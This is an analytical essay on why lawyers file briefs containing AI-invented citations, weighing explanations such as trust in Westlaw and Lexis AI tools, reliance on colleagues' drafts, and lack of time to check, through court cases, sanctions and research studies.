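A lawyer facing sanctions has a reason to say the error came from a respected product, because relying on Westlaw sounds more careful than asking ChatGPT. Judges seldom have to test the claim, since the lawyer who signed the filing is responsible either way. The evidence that a product caused the error is therefore stronger in some cases than in others.

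This explanation is strongest in *Farris*. Steven Howe, a Kentucky lawyer with a 40-year career, was appealing a sentence that a judge had increased because of his client's leading role in drug trafficking. According to Law360's *6th Circ. Axes Atty For 'Inexcusable' AI 'Transgressions'*, the file name of his main brief was "CoCounsel Skill Results", and the metadata listed CoCounsel, Westlaw's AI platform, as the author. The authorities he cited were real, but three quotations were invented and the brief misstated two of the court's own decisions. It cited *United States v. Washington* as reversing an increase like his client's, but the court had upheld the increase in that case.

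Howe said that a staff member had uploaded trial court documents to CoCounsel to create a first draft, and that he had then worked on it for six hours. He admitted that the false quotations came from AI and that he had not properly verified the result. The Sixth Circuit refused to pay him for the appeal, removed him from the case and sent its opinion to the chief judge to consider discipline.

CoCounsel's role is clear enough, but Howe did not say he trusted it because it came from Westlaw. He said he was not familiar with the program and had never used it in this way for an appeal. This explanation is closer to the pleas of ignorance in the early ChatGPT cases. The judges raised the question of trust, citing Magesh and colleagues and warning that lawyers must know a tool's faults even when it comes from "trusted legal technology providers".

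The D.C. lawyer's case is less clear because he used three programs on his brief. He said he inserted quotations and cases from Lexis without checking them, then edited the brief with ProWritingAid and Grammarly. At one point he used ProWritingAid to replace all the square brackets with parentheses. Law360's *Atty Sanctioned For 'Reckless' AI Use In DC FCA Case*, which appears to cover the same case, names the lawyer as Ellis and reports that he suspected that the two editing programs had inserted the errors and Lexis+ AI had failed to catch them. Data Privacy and Security Insider calls the Lexis product a cite-checking tool and reports that the brief contained an error in every case it cited.

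Ellis's suspicion is plausible for some of the errors. An AI editor could have added the quotation marks he found around passages he had meant as paraphrases, much as ChatGPT added quotations to Mostafavi's brief in *Noland*. An editor seems a less likely source of the nonexistent case, and Ellis blamed himself, not any program, for misinterpreting precedent. His account does not establish whether Lexis supplied any of the false material, but it does show that Lexis had warned him to check and that he had never had a problem with the tool before.

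The Louisiana lawyer's explanation is harder to accept. She told the court that she had mistakenly "verified" her citations in Westlaw Precision, which she called an AI-assisted research tool, when she should have used Westlaw's standalone database. A search for an invented citation in a case database should return no matching case, so her account makes sense only if she asked an AI feature about the citations and relied on its answer. That would be an example of mistaking the AI for the database, but she could not produce the research history to confirm it. She said another lawyer had produced the AI-generated citations and was now suspended from practice. She also admitted that she had not independently verified every citation. There is therefore no good evidence that a Westlaw product invented anything.

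In October 2026, in *Mercante v. Tarzia*, a federal court in New York reviewed filings whose author had admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them, Demir reports. The trust explanation predicts this kind of unchecked reliance. The admission does not show that the tool was wrong, because an unconfirmed proposition can still be correct.

In other cases, the product appears only as a possible excuse or a guess. In *Cassata*, a New York suit over an alleged house collapse, a supervising lawyer told the judge that he believed his firm had recently acquired an AI-enhanced version of Westlaw. The New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage* suggests that this was perhaps "a misplaced excuse". In 2025 a federal court in Washington, D.C., suspected the use of CoCounsel because a brief contained a stray citation to "case text", according to the NDNY Federal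 Court Bar Association's *The Growing Misuse of Gen AI in Federal Court*. Casetext was the company behind CoCounsel until Thomson Reuters bought the business. Lawyers also used legal research products in *Lacey v. State Farm*, but that case is more about how colleagues shared the work.

### What the companies promised

Advertising gave lawyers some reason to trust these products. In February 2024 a Thomson Reuters executive said that RAG "dramatically reduces hallucinations to nearly zero" in Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research. Magesh and colleagues tested the product three months later and found hallucinations in a third of its answers. LexisNexis advertised "linked hallucination-free legal citations".

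The companies' defence depends on what "hallucination" means. LexisNexis could say that its promise covered the citations, and that its links did lead to real documents. One Thomson Reuters executive appeared to use the word only for invented cases, statutes or regulations, so the promise would not cover a false description of a real case. But in a December 2023 press release, another executive at the company defined hallucinations as "responses that sound plausible but are completely false", which would include many false descriptions. Magesh and colleagues object that on the narrowest definition, a tool that answered every question with a link to *Brown v. Board of Education* would be hallucination-free. A real case is of little use to a lawyer if it doesn't support the argument.

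The companies can also point out that they warn their users. This is a good reply to Ellis, who admitted ignoring the warning. But a general warning to check citations applies equally to good and bad answers, so it doesn't help a lawyer decide which ones need the most attention. If most of the answers a lawyer checks are right, the warning is easy to treat as a formality.

It is hard to tell how much the advertising mattered. In the 18 explanations that 404 Media published, no lawyer blames an advertisement, even though doing so would shift some responsibility to the company. Lawyers' long experience with the databases may have created more of the trust than anything the companies said about AI.

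### What a lawyer would need to know

The ABA's Formal Opinion 512 allows lawyers to check a tool's output less when earlier testing gives them a "reasonable basis for relying on its results". In *From Process to Evidence*, Williams (2026) argues that lawyers lack the evidence to follow this guidance. They would need to know how often a tool fails at the task they give it, how serious its failures are, and how likely someone is to catch them. Studies such as the one by Magesh and colleagues measure how often particular products failed at one point in time, but Williams finds that they do not grade the severity of errors or measure how easily people detect them.

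Williams found that the rules and guidance for New York's courts often call for this missing knowledge. Under a model rule that New York judges have been able to adopt since June 2026, anyone using AI in a filing is expected to understand each tool's "capabilities and limitations". The state bar association tells lawyers to vet tools for reliability, though it concedes that independent benchmarks are not available. The court system approves AI tools for its own judges and staff, but approval means only that a product is technologically safe to use, not that it suits any particular legal task.

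Lawyers can learn from their own experience with a tool only if they check its answers. Suppose 17% of the answers contain an error and errors are independent. A lawyer who carefully checked 25 answers would have only about a 1% chance of finding nothing wrong. If the error rate fell to 2%, that chance would be about 60%, so the lawyer could easily conclude that the tool never fails. Ellis's record of never having had a problem is weaker evidence than 25 checked answers would be in either case, because a lawyer who does not check can go a long time without noticing an error.

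Williams's argument explains why lawyers may misjudge a tool, but it gives them little excuse for filing a false citation. A lawyer doesn't need to know the error rate to open a case and read it, and Williams accepts that citation checking is a well-defined task with adequate software to help. The lack of evidence matters more for omissions. If a tool misses the decision that controls the case, its answer won't reveal the omission, and the lawyer can discover it only by redoing the research. A lawyer in that position can fairly say that it was hard to know how far to trust the product. Howe could not say this about his three invented quotations, because each was attributed to a real source that he could have checked.

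## The explanation that someone else was supposed to check

Howe said a staff member produced the CoCounsel draft that he later signed. In many of the sanctioned filings, one person likewise used the AI and another signed. The signing lawyer then tells the court that a competent colleague had done the research, so repeating it seemed unnecessary. 404 Media's reporters found this kind of explanation more often than any other.

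### Why lawyers sign other people's research

Lawyers have always divided their work. Partners give research to junior lawyers, busy firms hire contract lawyers by the day, and a lawyer from another state relies on a local one who knows the court. This saves clients money, because a partner who repeated all of a junior's research would roughly double the bill. Even *Verify, Guide, Train* (Robinson, Dickens and Gershenfeld, 2026), an article urging lawyers to verify AI output, calls trust in colleagues a staple of effective teamwork.

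That trust used to have a sound basis, because a drafter normally had to find a case before quoting it. A careless junior might misread a decision or give the wrong page, but would hardly ever cite a case that didn't exist, so a reviewer took little risk by not checking that the cases existed. With AI, a citation no longer shows that anyone has opened the case. The reviewer may not know this, because the draft can look just like one that a person researched, and so may assume that the drafter found the cases. Meanwhile, the drafter may treat the draft as a rough version that someone else will check before filing.

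Psychologists call a related effect diffusion of responsibility, meaning that people feel less obliged to act when others could act instead. In a 1968 experiment by John Darley and Bibb Latané, students heard over an intercom what they took to be another student having a seizure. Of those who thought nobody else could hear, 85% went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 31% of those who thought four others were listening. The lawyers' situation differs in that a reviewer who believes a colleague has already checked the citations sees no problem, whereas the students could hear that the seizure was still going on.

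Adding people can therefore make a filing less safe. Suppose a lawyer working alone checks the citations in 19 briefs out of 20. If three lawyers share the work and each, counting on the others, checks only half the time, one brief in eight goes out unchecked, even if their lapses are independent. Each would have to check about 63% of the time to match the lawyer working alone.

### Lacey v. State Farm: an outline that nobody checked

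Two firms, Ellis George and K&L Gates, represented Jackie Lacey in her lawsuit against the insurer State Farm. In April 2025 Michael Wilner, a retired magistrate judge serving as the court's special master in a dispute over documents, asked for a short extra brief. Trent Copeland of Ellis George was preparing for a trial due to start on 14 April, so he emailed his colleagues an outline to build on. He had made it partly with CoCounsel, Westlaw Precision and Google Gemini, according to ABA Journal's *Sanctions imposed for 'collective debacle' involving AI hallucinations and 2 firms*, but he didn't tell them he had used AI. K&L Gates blocked its lawyers from using CoCounsel until they had completed the firm's training, but this didn't stop them from receiving CoCounsel's output by email.

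Keian Vahedy, an associate at K&L Gates, drafted the brief. He had once worked at Ellis George and thought highly of its standards. He told Wilner that he had verified the cases he found himself on Westlaw, but had assumed the ones in the outline were already checked. Ryan Keech, a K&L Gates partner, gave high-level comments and presumed that someone would check the citations before filing. Copeland's firm took charge of finalising the brief, and Copeland assumed that someone had already checked them.

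The lawyers filed the brief around noon on 14 April. About nine of its 27 citations were wrong in some way, and at least two of the cases did not exist. Wilner tried to read some of the authorities, couldn't find one case or a long quotation attributed to another, and emailed the lawyers at about four o'clock. Two hours later they filed a new version with those two items replaced. In the covering email, Vahedy described them as "inadvertently included". The new version still contained about half a dozen AI errors.

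Keech later explained that he had thought the problem was limited to the two items Wilner had named and probably came from difficulties uploading the document. The next day Wilner issued an order to show cause. Copeland, Keech and Vahedy then each checked every citation and had their lists of errors ready by 18 April, so the check they had all left to someone else took three days at most.

Wilner struck the briefs, refused the documents Lacey wanted, and ordered the two firms to pay a total of $31,100. He thought the second filing was perhaps the worst part of the affair. He also admitted that the authorities had persuaded him, or at least intrigued him, and that he had almost put them in an order.

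Vahedy's account is the best evidence in these cases that delegation itself stops people from checking. Working on one brief over a few days, with access to Westlaw throughout, he checked the cases he had found but not the ones he had received. He was not a neutral witness, but Wilner saw no reason to doubt the sworn statements, and the lawyers handed over the outline that supported them. Trust in a colleague doesn't excuse the second filing, though. By then the lawyers knew that at least two citations had gone through both firms without anyone looking them up, which should have made them doubt the rest.

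### Wadsworth v. Walmart: signatures on unseen motions

Two of the lawyers in *Wadsworth v. Walmart*, a suit over a fire, apparently never saw the filing they had signed. Rudwin Ayala, of the large national firm Morgan & Morgan, wrote a set of motions about what evidence the jury should hear, then uploaded them to the firm's own AI platform and asked it to add case law. Eight of the nine cases cited in the motions did not exist. The motions also carried the electronic signatures of Ayala's supervisor, T. Michael Morgan, and of Taly Goody, the local counsel.

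Morgan (2025), in *Declaration of T. Michael Morgan in Response to Order to Show Cause*, makes about as good a case as a signing lawyer could for relying on a colleague. Ayala had 15 years' experience and a top peer rating, he had led the case for nearly a year, and nobody had raised any concern about his work. The lead lawyer normally filed motions without showing them to Morgan first. Morgan added that if he had known about the AI, he would have required the arguments and citations to be fully verified.

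Judge Kelly Rankin accepted that Morgan and Goody's reliance was "understandable" but still penalised them. His *Order on Sanctions and Other Disciplinary Action* (U.S. District Court for the District of Wyoming, 2025) cites a 1989 Supreme Court decision for the rule that a signing lawyer's duty is "nondelegable". Rankin allowed that the decision might have been closer if either lawyer had made some inquiry, but neither had.

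Rankin also thought that a reader could have spotted the fake cases without knowing that AI had been used. None of the citations gave the page of the relevant passage, and the supposedly unpublished decisions had only a year, where Westlaw and Lexis would supply a full date. This is a good answer to someone who never opened the motions, but looking for incomplete citations is less help to reviewers in general, because a model can easily produce a complete one.

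### Contractors, clerks, local counsel and clients

Ayala was a senior lawyer, but others relied on people they had much less reason to trust. A Florida lawyer in 404 Media's collection was handling an appeal for free and realised he lacked appellate experience, so he hired a freelance paralegal at his own expense. He then read, finalised and filed the paralegal's draft without reviewing its authorities. Inexperience is a good reason to get help, but it also makes a lawyer less likely to notice that an authority looks odd.

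A Hawaii lawyer used a per-diem attorney (one paid by the day) whom the lawyer had worked with before and trusted. The court imposed a $100 sanction for citing an invented case and attributing quotations from real cases to it. Even afterwards, the lawyer wasn't sure whether the per-diem attorney had used AI.

A Texas lawyer was without his usual assistant when his law clerk told him that a response was finished. He read it right away but did not thoroughly check the cases it cited. He told the court that he doesn't use AI and hadn't known that the clerk did. His staff must now give him a printout of every case they cite, with the relevant passage marked, so a clerk will discover an invented case before the lawyer sees the draft.

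Each of these three accounts comes from the lawyer who signed the filing. The paralegal, the per-diem attorney and the clerk might have described their instructions differently, but all three were in a weak position to contradict the lawyer who had hired them.

Yen-Yi Anderson, a New York lawyer defending an online retailer in Philadelphia, told the court that she had asked a new law clerk to "double confirm" every citation in a motion she signed, and that the clerk had assured her it was done. The federal judge's ruling, *Lifetime Well LLC v. IBSpot.com Inc* (Kearney, 2026), lists eight places where the motion misused or misquoted authorities. The clerk had done the research with Lexis+ AI and Protégé. Nobody rechecked the motion, even after opposing counsel flagged one false quotation and, on the same day, Anderson's firm caught the clerk secretly using AI in two other cases.

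After the show-cause order, the clerk produced a spreadsheet explaining each citation. Anderson's firm ran the explanations through AI detectors, which labelled them machine-written. These detectors make mistakes, and even a correct result can't show whether a case supports a point. Kearney noted that Anderson, in her answer, did not identify any time when she had examined the cases herself.

Anderson needed a local partner because lawyers from elsewhere can usually appear in a federal court only if a member of its bar sponsors them. Jeffrey Goldin, who sponsored her, signed and filed the motion without reading the cases. He has since arranged to receive filings at least 48 hours before the deadline, along with all the decisions they cite. In a federal case in Delaware, local counsel said he had received a brief at the last minute. He still took responsibility for its errors, according to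 Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. A sponsor in that position can refuse to sign or ask for more time, but both are awkward when a colleague from another firm has done all the work and the client may miss a deadline.

The work is divided more formally in England, where solicitors usually run a case and instruct a barrister to draft the legal arguments. In *Ayinde*, a homelessness case against a London council, a trainee barrister cited five cases that did not exist. The law centre that had instructed her said it relied on specialist barristers and did not normally verify the authorities they cited. In June 2025 the High Court considered the case together with *Al-Haroun*, in which a solicitor had relied on his client's legal research. The client, who was claiming about £90 million from a Qatari bank, had used AI tools among other sources. Of the 45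 authorities put before the court, 18 did not exist. The judges found it extraordinary that a lawyer should depend on a client for legal research. They referred the lawyers in both cases to their regulators.

A solicitor who relies on a barrister can point to the barrister's training and professional duty. In *Al-Haroun*, the solicitor relied on the client, who had neither, so the usual defence of dividing the work doesn't apply.

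### Sullivan & Cromwell's two safeguards

Most of these lawyers had no system for catching the errors, or bypassed the one they had. Sullivan & Cromwell, one of the most prestigious firms in the United States, had two safeguards, but the emergency motion it filed on 9 April 2026 in the bankruptcy case of Prince Global Holdings still contained false citations. An opposing firm, Boies Schiller Flexner, found them. Boies Schiller had itself missed AI errors in a filing by its co-counsel in another case. The Volokh Conspiracy's *AI Hallucinations in Filing by a Top Law Firm* (2026) reprints the apology letter from Andrew Dietderich, the Sullivan & Cromwell partner in charge.

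The first safeguard was a set of rules on AI use. Lawyers at the firm could not use generative AI until they had completed two training modules, which included the instruction to "trust nothing and verify everything". The office manual also required them to check all AI output independently. Dietderich wrote that this policy had not been followed. The second safeguard was the firm's ordinary review of legal citations, which applies whether or not anyone has used AI. It also failed to catch the errors.

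Above the Law's *Sullivan & Cromwell Files Emergency ‘Please Don’t Sanction Us For All These* (2026) reports about 40 corrections across several filings, for errors that included wrong page and volume numbers and quotations that were not in the cases. Dietderich attributed some of the mistakes to people and said that only the main motion contained AI errors. The review had therefore missed human errors too, which suggests that it was weak in general and not just unprepared for AI.

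Joe Patrice, who wrote the Above the Law article, thinks that AI weakens this kind of layered review. As software takes over more of the early steps, people join the process later, see what looks like finished work and edit it more lightly. This is plausible, but Patrice concedes that he doesn't know how much of the firm's process was automated. A strict policy could also have given reviewers another reason to assume that the drafter had checked. In his letter, Dietderich took responsibility without naming anyone else or saying whether the reviewers had opened the cited cases, so it doesn't show whether either explanation is right.

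### How courts divided the blame

Judges agree that a lawyer who signs a filing can't escape responsibility by blaming the person who drafted it, but they differ on whether the signer or the drafter deserves the heavier penalty.

| Case | Person who supplied the AI material | Those who relied on it |
|---|---|---|
| *Wadsworth* | $3,000 fine and removal from the case | $1,000 fine each for the supervisor and local counsel |
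| *Fenix* | $3,000 sanction | $10,000 sanction for the co-counsel who signed |
| *Lifetime Well* | No court sanction, but the firm dismissed the clerk | $4,000 for lead counsel, no fine for local counsel |
| *Lacey* | No individual penalty | No individual penalty; the two firms share $31,100 |
| *Ayinde* | £2,000 in costs for the barrister | £2,000 in costs for the law centre |

Rankin punished Ayala, the drafter, most because Ayala had used the tool and had access to proper research databases. In *Fenix*, a California case that Kearney summarises, the judge did the opposite. The drafter had not disclosed that she used ChatGPT, but the signing firm had skipped its standard check of other firms' contributions because it knew her well. Kearney fined Anderson but not Goldin. He criticised Anderson for dismissing a beginner before reflecting on her own duties, and gave Goldin credit for accepting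 responsibility and taking a course. The Delaware judge likewise imposed $3,000 sanctions on two lawyers and none on local counsel, though all three had broken professional rules. In *Johnson v. Dunn*, a federal judge in Alabama chose a public reprimand and disqualification over fines.

The amounts are a poor guide to who caused what, because they depend partly on candour, money and the number of errors. But they show that a lawyer who signs without reading anything can't predict whether a court will treat that as the lesser or the greater fault.

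### Does delegation cause the failure or move it?

Courts ask a signing lawyer to open the cases a filing cites, not to repeat a colleague's search for every relevant decision. In *Lacey*, there were 27 citations to check. A signing lawyer can't redo everything a colleague did, so relying on the colleague's choice of cases is much easier to justify than leaving those cases unread.

The explanation is often an accurate account of what happened, and it is easier to confirm than a plea of ignorance because emails, drafts and several witnesses can support it. It also accounts for people whom the previous explanations miss. Vahedy said that he had never used AI for legal research, Goody did not use it in her practice, and the Texas lawyer avoided it altogether. They trusted another person, as Peter LoDuca did when he signed Schwartz's research in *Mata*, rather than mistaking a chatbot for a search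 engine or trusting a legal research product too much.

But delegation can only explain why a second person missed the error. The first person still passed on unchecked material, usually for a reason unrelated to delegation. Ayala told Morgan that he had thought the firm's AI tool was fully capable of researching and drafting briefs, even though the firm had trained its lawyers on the tool when introducing it in November 2024. Anderson said her clerk relied entirely on AI for even basic research. Many sanctioned lawyers worked alone. Half of the firms in Pfefferkorn's sample were solo practices, and although some of these lawyers may have hired outside help, others, like Mostafavi in *Noland*, did the work themselves.

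Morgan said he would have demanded a full check if he had known about the AI, which suggests that requiring drafters to disclose its use would help. Robinson and colleagues recommend that firms do this. Reviewers would then know about AI use that they tend to miss when work is divided, and disclosure might well have changed what Vahedy did with the outline. It can't be enough by itself, because drafters already know they used AI and may still not check its output. Wilkins knew that Claude had invented quotations in his brief and filed the next version unread. Copeland knew where his outline came from and had read the State Bar of California's guidance on AI, including the duty to double-check sources. He told Wilner that he had sent notes instead of fuller work because his trial was about to begin.

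## The explanation that checking takes time nobody pays for

Copeland's trial was about to start when he sent the outline. Other lawyers have blamed a short deadline, a full caseload or a case they were handling for free. Even a lawyer who knows that chatbots invent cases, distrusts the Westlaw and Lexis tools, and doubts the colleague who wrote the draft can run out of time to check.

The best argument for this explanation is that AI can draft a brief in minutes, but lawyers read court decisions no faster than before. A lawyer who researches a brief by hand normally reads the cases first, as part of drafting. With an AI draft, reading the cases is most of the remaining work, and it comes last, when the document already looks finished and the deadline is close. If the lawyer has taken on more cases or agreed to lower fees because drafting is faster, the time saved is no longer available for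 checking.

### What it takes to check 20 authorities

These figures are illustrative, not measured. Suppose a brief cites 20 authorities, and each takes 2 minutes to look up and another 12 minutes to read for the relevant point. Confirming that all 20 exist takes 40 minutes, and confirming that they support the brief takes another 4 hours. Suppose also that the lawyer would need 12 hours to research and write the brief without AI, or one hour to produce and edit an AI draft.

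| How the lawyer prepares the brief | Total time |
|---|---|
| AI draft, no checks | 1 hour |
| AI draft and existence check | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| AI draft and both checks | 5 hours 40 minutes |
| By hand, reading the cases along the way | 12 hours |

Checking takes more than 80% of the time spent on the fully checked AI brief. The lawyer still saves over six hours compared with working by hand, but a lawyer who skips both checks saves eleven. In two hours, the lawyer could finish the draft and look up every citation, but could read just one of the cases.

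These times vary widely. Searching an opinion for a quotation takes seconds, while deciding whether a long opinion supports a disputed point can take an hour. Some briefs also take far less than 12 hours to write without AI. A lawyer who files the same kind of motion every month already knows the cases and might need only four hours, so using AI and checking everything would take longer.

### Yuvaraj's paradox

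Joshua Yuvaraj, who teaches law at the University of Auckland, has made a general argument out of this problem. Yuvaraj (2025), in *The Verification-Value Paradox*, argues that as AI makes lawyers more efficient, the need to check its output by hand grows correspondingly, so its net value to them is often negligible. Austin (2026), in a post also called *The Verification-Value Paradox*, gives the idea as an equation:

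Net value of AI = efficiency gains − verification costs

The gains from using AI include savings in time, salaries and other resources. The costs are those of checking the output by hand for accuracy, completeness and relevance, according to the definition quoted in Above the Law's *Like Lawyers In Pompeii*. In *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI*, Yuvaraj (2025) hypothesizes that gains and costs rise together because the more lawyers trust AI, the more its mistakes cost their clients.

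In *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox*, published on the Canadian legal website Slaw, a critic objected that Yuvaraj had not tested the claim. The critic noted that the paper lacks studies of practitioners or time-motion analysis, which would record how long each step takes. The critic added that lawyers have always had to verify research, whoever did it, and that editing a decent draft is faster than starting from a blank page. In the comments, a lawyer with more than thirty years in practice replied that AI creates a new kind of checking, because it can take quite a while to be sure that a case doesn't exist.

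The critic is right about the missing evidence, and the answer depends heavily on the assumed numbers. The Above the Law article describes a hypothetical in which AI does research that would otherwise take ten hours and returns 25 citations, and it guesses that checking them could take eight hours or more. At 14 minutes per citation, as in the example above, checking would take just under six hours.

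Whether the paradox holds also depends on what verification includes. If it includes looking for what the AI tool missed, which Williams notes would mean redoing the research, it takes about as long as working without AI, and the paradox is true almost by definition. But courts require only that the lawyer look up and read the cases in the filing. The randomised trial of law students described earlier suggests that AI can still save time, though the students may not have read every case as a court would require, and the savings would shrink if they had.

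Even if Yuvaraj is right, the paradox is a reason to use AI less. It explains unchecked filings only if lawyers keep using AI but stop checking its output. *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, a 2026 paper about automation in general, not law, models how that can happen. In the model, the cost of automating a task keeps falling while checking stays expensive because it needs scarce experts, which creates economic pressure to use the output unchecked. In the 20-authority example, full checking cuts the lawyer's saving from eleven hours to a little over six, so AI saves the most time for the lawyers who check least.

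The Slaw critic also claims that many litigators did not read the cases they cited even before AI, which would weaken the whole explanation. They reused templates with the citations already in them, relied on the summaries printed above decisions, or passed old briefs from one junior to the next. If so, the shortage of reading time predates AI, and AI made an old shortcut more dangerous, because a citation copied from an old brief usually at least led to a real case. The critic gives no figures for this, and the lawyer who replied had never seen it happen.

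### Who pays for checking

A lawyer who charges by the hour can bill for checking. LLRX's *Artificial Intelligence, ABA Formal Opinion 512 And Access To Justice* explains that the ABA's opinion requires such lawyers to charge for the time they actually spend. In an example quoted in *privity of contract or buyers remorse* (2026), a lawyer who drafts a pleading with AI in 15 minutes may charge for those 15 minutes plus any time spent reviewing the draft. At $300 an hour, a lawyer would earn $300 for the brief with 20 authorities if it were unchecked and $1,700 if it were fully checked.

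Under hourly billing, clients therefore do pay for checking unless they refuse. *The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing* (2026) describes clients resisting hourly charges for AI-drafted work while checking becomes the main demand on lawyers' time. A client who has heard that AI writes briefs in minutes may object to paying for almost five hours of checking, and a lawyer who expects that objection may check less.

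With a fixed fee, the lawyer gets no extra pay for checking. If the fee is $2,000, a lawyer who files the brief unchecked earns $2,000 for an hour's work, while one who checks it fully earns about $353 an hour. Under Opinion 512, the usual fixed fee may also become unreasonable if AI makes the work much faster. The Illinois State Bar Association (2025) quotes the opinion as treating any fee for little or no work as unreasonable, whether hourly, fixed or contingent.

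LLRX's article argues that ABA Formal Opinion 512 is wrong about fixed fees. Josten (2025), in *Is ABA Formal Opinion 512 off the mark?*, calls the opinion's limits on alternatives to hourly billing potentially troubling. His article appears on the website of Thomson Reuters, which sells AI tools to lawyers and so has an interest in how much they can earn from using them. If a lawyer bases the new fee only on the hour of drafting, it leaves no money for reading the cases to check them. A lawyer who includes that reading in the price can point to real work that justifies it.

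A lawyer on a contingent fee receives a share of what the client wins, and nothing if the client loses. Checking brings in no extra money unless it affects the result. Failing to check can hurt the result, as in *Lacey*, where the special master refused Lacey the documents she wanted. Lawyers who work for free have no fee to cover checking. The Florida lawyer who hired a freelance paralegal for an appeal he was handling for free was already paying for help himself.

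How lawyers are paid cannot be the whole problem, because large commercial firms mostly bill by the hour, and lawyers at one of them, Sullivan & Cromwell, still filed false citations.

The databases cost money too. Cheong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?*, interviewed a lawyer in Washington State who takes public defence cases without belonging to an office. The lawyer could not afford Westlaw and had only Fastcase, which came free with state bar membership. A limited database can make the existence check slower and less certain. Suppose 5 of the 20 citations don't appear in it and each takes another 20 minutes to track down elsewhere. The check then takes 2 hours 20 minutes instead of 40 minutes. Lawyers practising alone or in small firms, who make up most of Pfefferkorn's sample, are more likely to face this problem than lawyers at large firms.

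### Three days in Indiana

Tae Sture, the Indiana lawyer who blamed a three-day deadline, represented a woman suing a juvenile detention center. His opponents filed a motion on 28 July 2025 to make his client hand over information, and his response was due on 31 July. At 11 p.m. that day, he filed his paralegal's draft, which he said he had no time to review carefully.

The brief cited two cases that did not exist. The first, *Perry v. City of Indianapolis*, had the docket number of a different case and the Westlaw number of a New York decision, *Rehal v. Weinstein*. The second used the name of a real case, *Berg v. Symons*, but gave the wrong page and court. The brief quoted it about tax returns, which the real *Berg* has nothing to do with. According to Sture, the paralegal said she had used Fastcase and no AI, but neither she nor Sture offered another explanation for the citations.

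The magistrate judge's report in *Davis v. Marion County Superior Court Juvenile Detention Center* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Indiana, 2025) gives two reasons for rejecting the deadline as an excuse. The parties had discussed the dispute with the court on 9 July, and Sture should have researched his position before a second conference on 23 July. He also subscribed to Lexis, and the judge wrote that checking the citations there would have taken "only a few minutes". The court itself found a non-existent citation in the two days between receiving the final brief and ruling.

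The magistrate judge recommended a $7,500 sanction, but in May 2026 the district judge imposed $2,000, citing recent guidance from the regional federal appeals court (Konnath, *Bad AI Citation Sanction Slashed Amid 7th Circ. Guidance*, 2026).

Sture's account does support part of the explanation. He was short of time when he gave the work to the paralegal, and three days is not long to read the authorities behind someone else's brief. But he could have caught both invented citations just by checking whether the authorities existed, and he had the database he needed to do that.

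### Midnight in Michigan

A group of Michigan lawyers could more plausibly say they had run out of time. In a filing that 404 Media published, they told the court that on the evening of 4 April 2025 they were struggling to assemble about 1,500 pages of exhibits due by midnight. Shortly before the deadline, they lost their internet connection and could not reach the court's electronic filing system. They said they normally checked AI output strictly, but in the confusion they missed incorrect text that AI had put in parentheses after five case citations.

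*Seither & Cherry Quad Cities, Inc. v. Oakland Automation, LLC* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, 2025) appears to concern the same filing. Judge F. Kay Behm found that the cited cases were real but some of the quotations and descriptions were false. Behm warned that a lawyer or judge who recognises a case may assume the description is right. The judge found no bad faith and ordered the lawyers to pay the other side's costs of $1,485.

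A shortage of time would explain these errors much better than it would explain Sture's. Looking up the five cases would have revealed nothing wrong, and reading them at 12 minutes each would have taken an hour that the lawyers may not have had that night. The outage can explain why they did not finish the check, but not why they left it until the last evening.

A South Carolina lawyer in 404 Media's collection said he had filed unchecked citations from Microsoft's Copilot out of "haste and a naïve understanding of the technology". He was asking for a preliminary injunction, which a party often needs quickly, so the haste is believable. But his naivety may have made checking seem unnecessary, in which case more time might not have helped.

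### Does time pressure make people rely on AI?

The most direct experiment on this explanation studied programmers, not lawyers. For *Offloading Score* (2026), Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues hired 40 freelance developers to build web applications using any AI tools they liked. Half had one hour and the other half had four. The researchers recorded the developers' screens and keystrokes, then used software to divide the work into steps. For the steps done with AI, a language model estimated how many steps a person would have needed without it.

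The offloading score is the fraction of steps that AI saved a developer, out of the steps the developer would have needed without it. It averaged 0.451 in the one-hour group and 0.308 in the four-hour group, a statistically significant difference. The one-hour group also more often reused AI output with little or no change (25.6% of labelled interactions, against 11.9%) and less often rejected it (15.6% against 22.8%).

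Simpler measures, such as the share of code that came from AI, showed no statistically significant difference between the groups. The researchers already accepted, based on earlier experiments including one on matching faces, that time pressure makes people rely more on tools. They were testing whether their new score would detect this, so the study is weaker evidence for the effect itself than the headline numbers suggest. The score also doesn't show whether the developers in a hurry missed more mistakes.

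*PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 26 researchers, again not lawyers, who edited AI-written text about scientific papers. Each used two interfaces, one with ordinary source citations and another, also called PaperTrail, that marked claims the papers did not support and points the AI had left out. They trusted the AI significantly less after using PaperTrail, but they relied on the AI's text just as much, judging by how much they changed it.

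The researchers think the participants kept the AI's text to avoid a mentally demanding task, and that limited time was partly responsible. The experiment can't confirm the role of time because it varied the interface, not the time allowed. But it does suggest that people can become more suspicious of AI output without doing more about it. This explanation assumes the same of lawyers who know the risk.

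The evidence from lawyers comes from interviews that Cheong and colleagues conducted with 16 current or former public defenders and one investigator. Public defenders represent people who cannot afford a lawyer. The researchers note that some in Louisiana have had as many as 1,000 clients, which leaves a few hours for each. Fully checking 20 authorities could take all of that time. One participant expected people short of time to be tempted to take AI output at face value, and wanted rules requiring a human check.

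That was a prediction about other people. All the participants stressed the need for human verification, and 59% had not used AI professionally. Many also said that legal research and writing were a fairly small part of their job and that they usually drafted motions from templates or earlier filings. The interviews are good evidence that public defenders lack time, but they do not show that this has led them to file unchecked AI output.

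Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reimagining Legal Fact Verification with GenAI*, interviewed 18 lawyers who work outside the courts, on matters such as company mergers and regulatory compliance. These lawyers check facts about companies and transactions, not case citations, and often have little time to reconcile large amounts of contradictory material. Most used AI, but mainly for low-risk work such as drafting and polishing language. They limited their use of it for checking facts because they worried about accuracy, confidentiality and liability. By their own account, then, they had not handed the riskiest part of their job over to AI, despite the time pressure.

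### What more time would fix

Lack of time better explains why lawyers cite real cases they haven't read than why they cite cases that don't exist. A lawyer with a good database can look up 20 citations in well under an hour, and Sture needed to look up only two to find the problem. A lawyer who files an invented case usually had time for that check but did not think it worth doing. Time may still have affected the decision, because even 40 minutes can seem too long for a check that the lawyer expects to find nothing wrong. But the lawyer expects that because they trust the tool or the colleague who wrote the draft.

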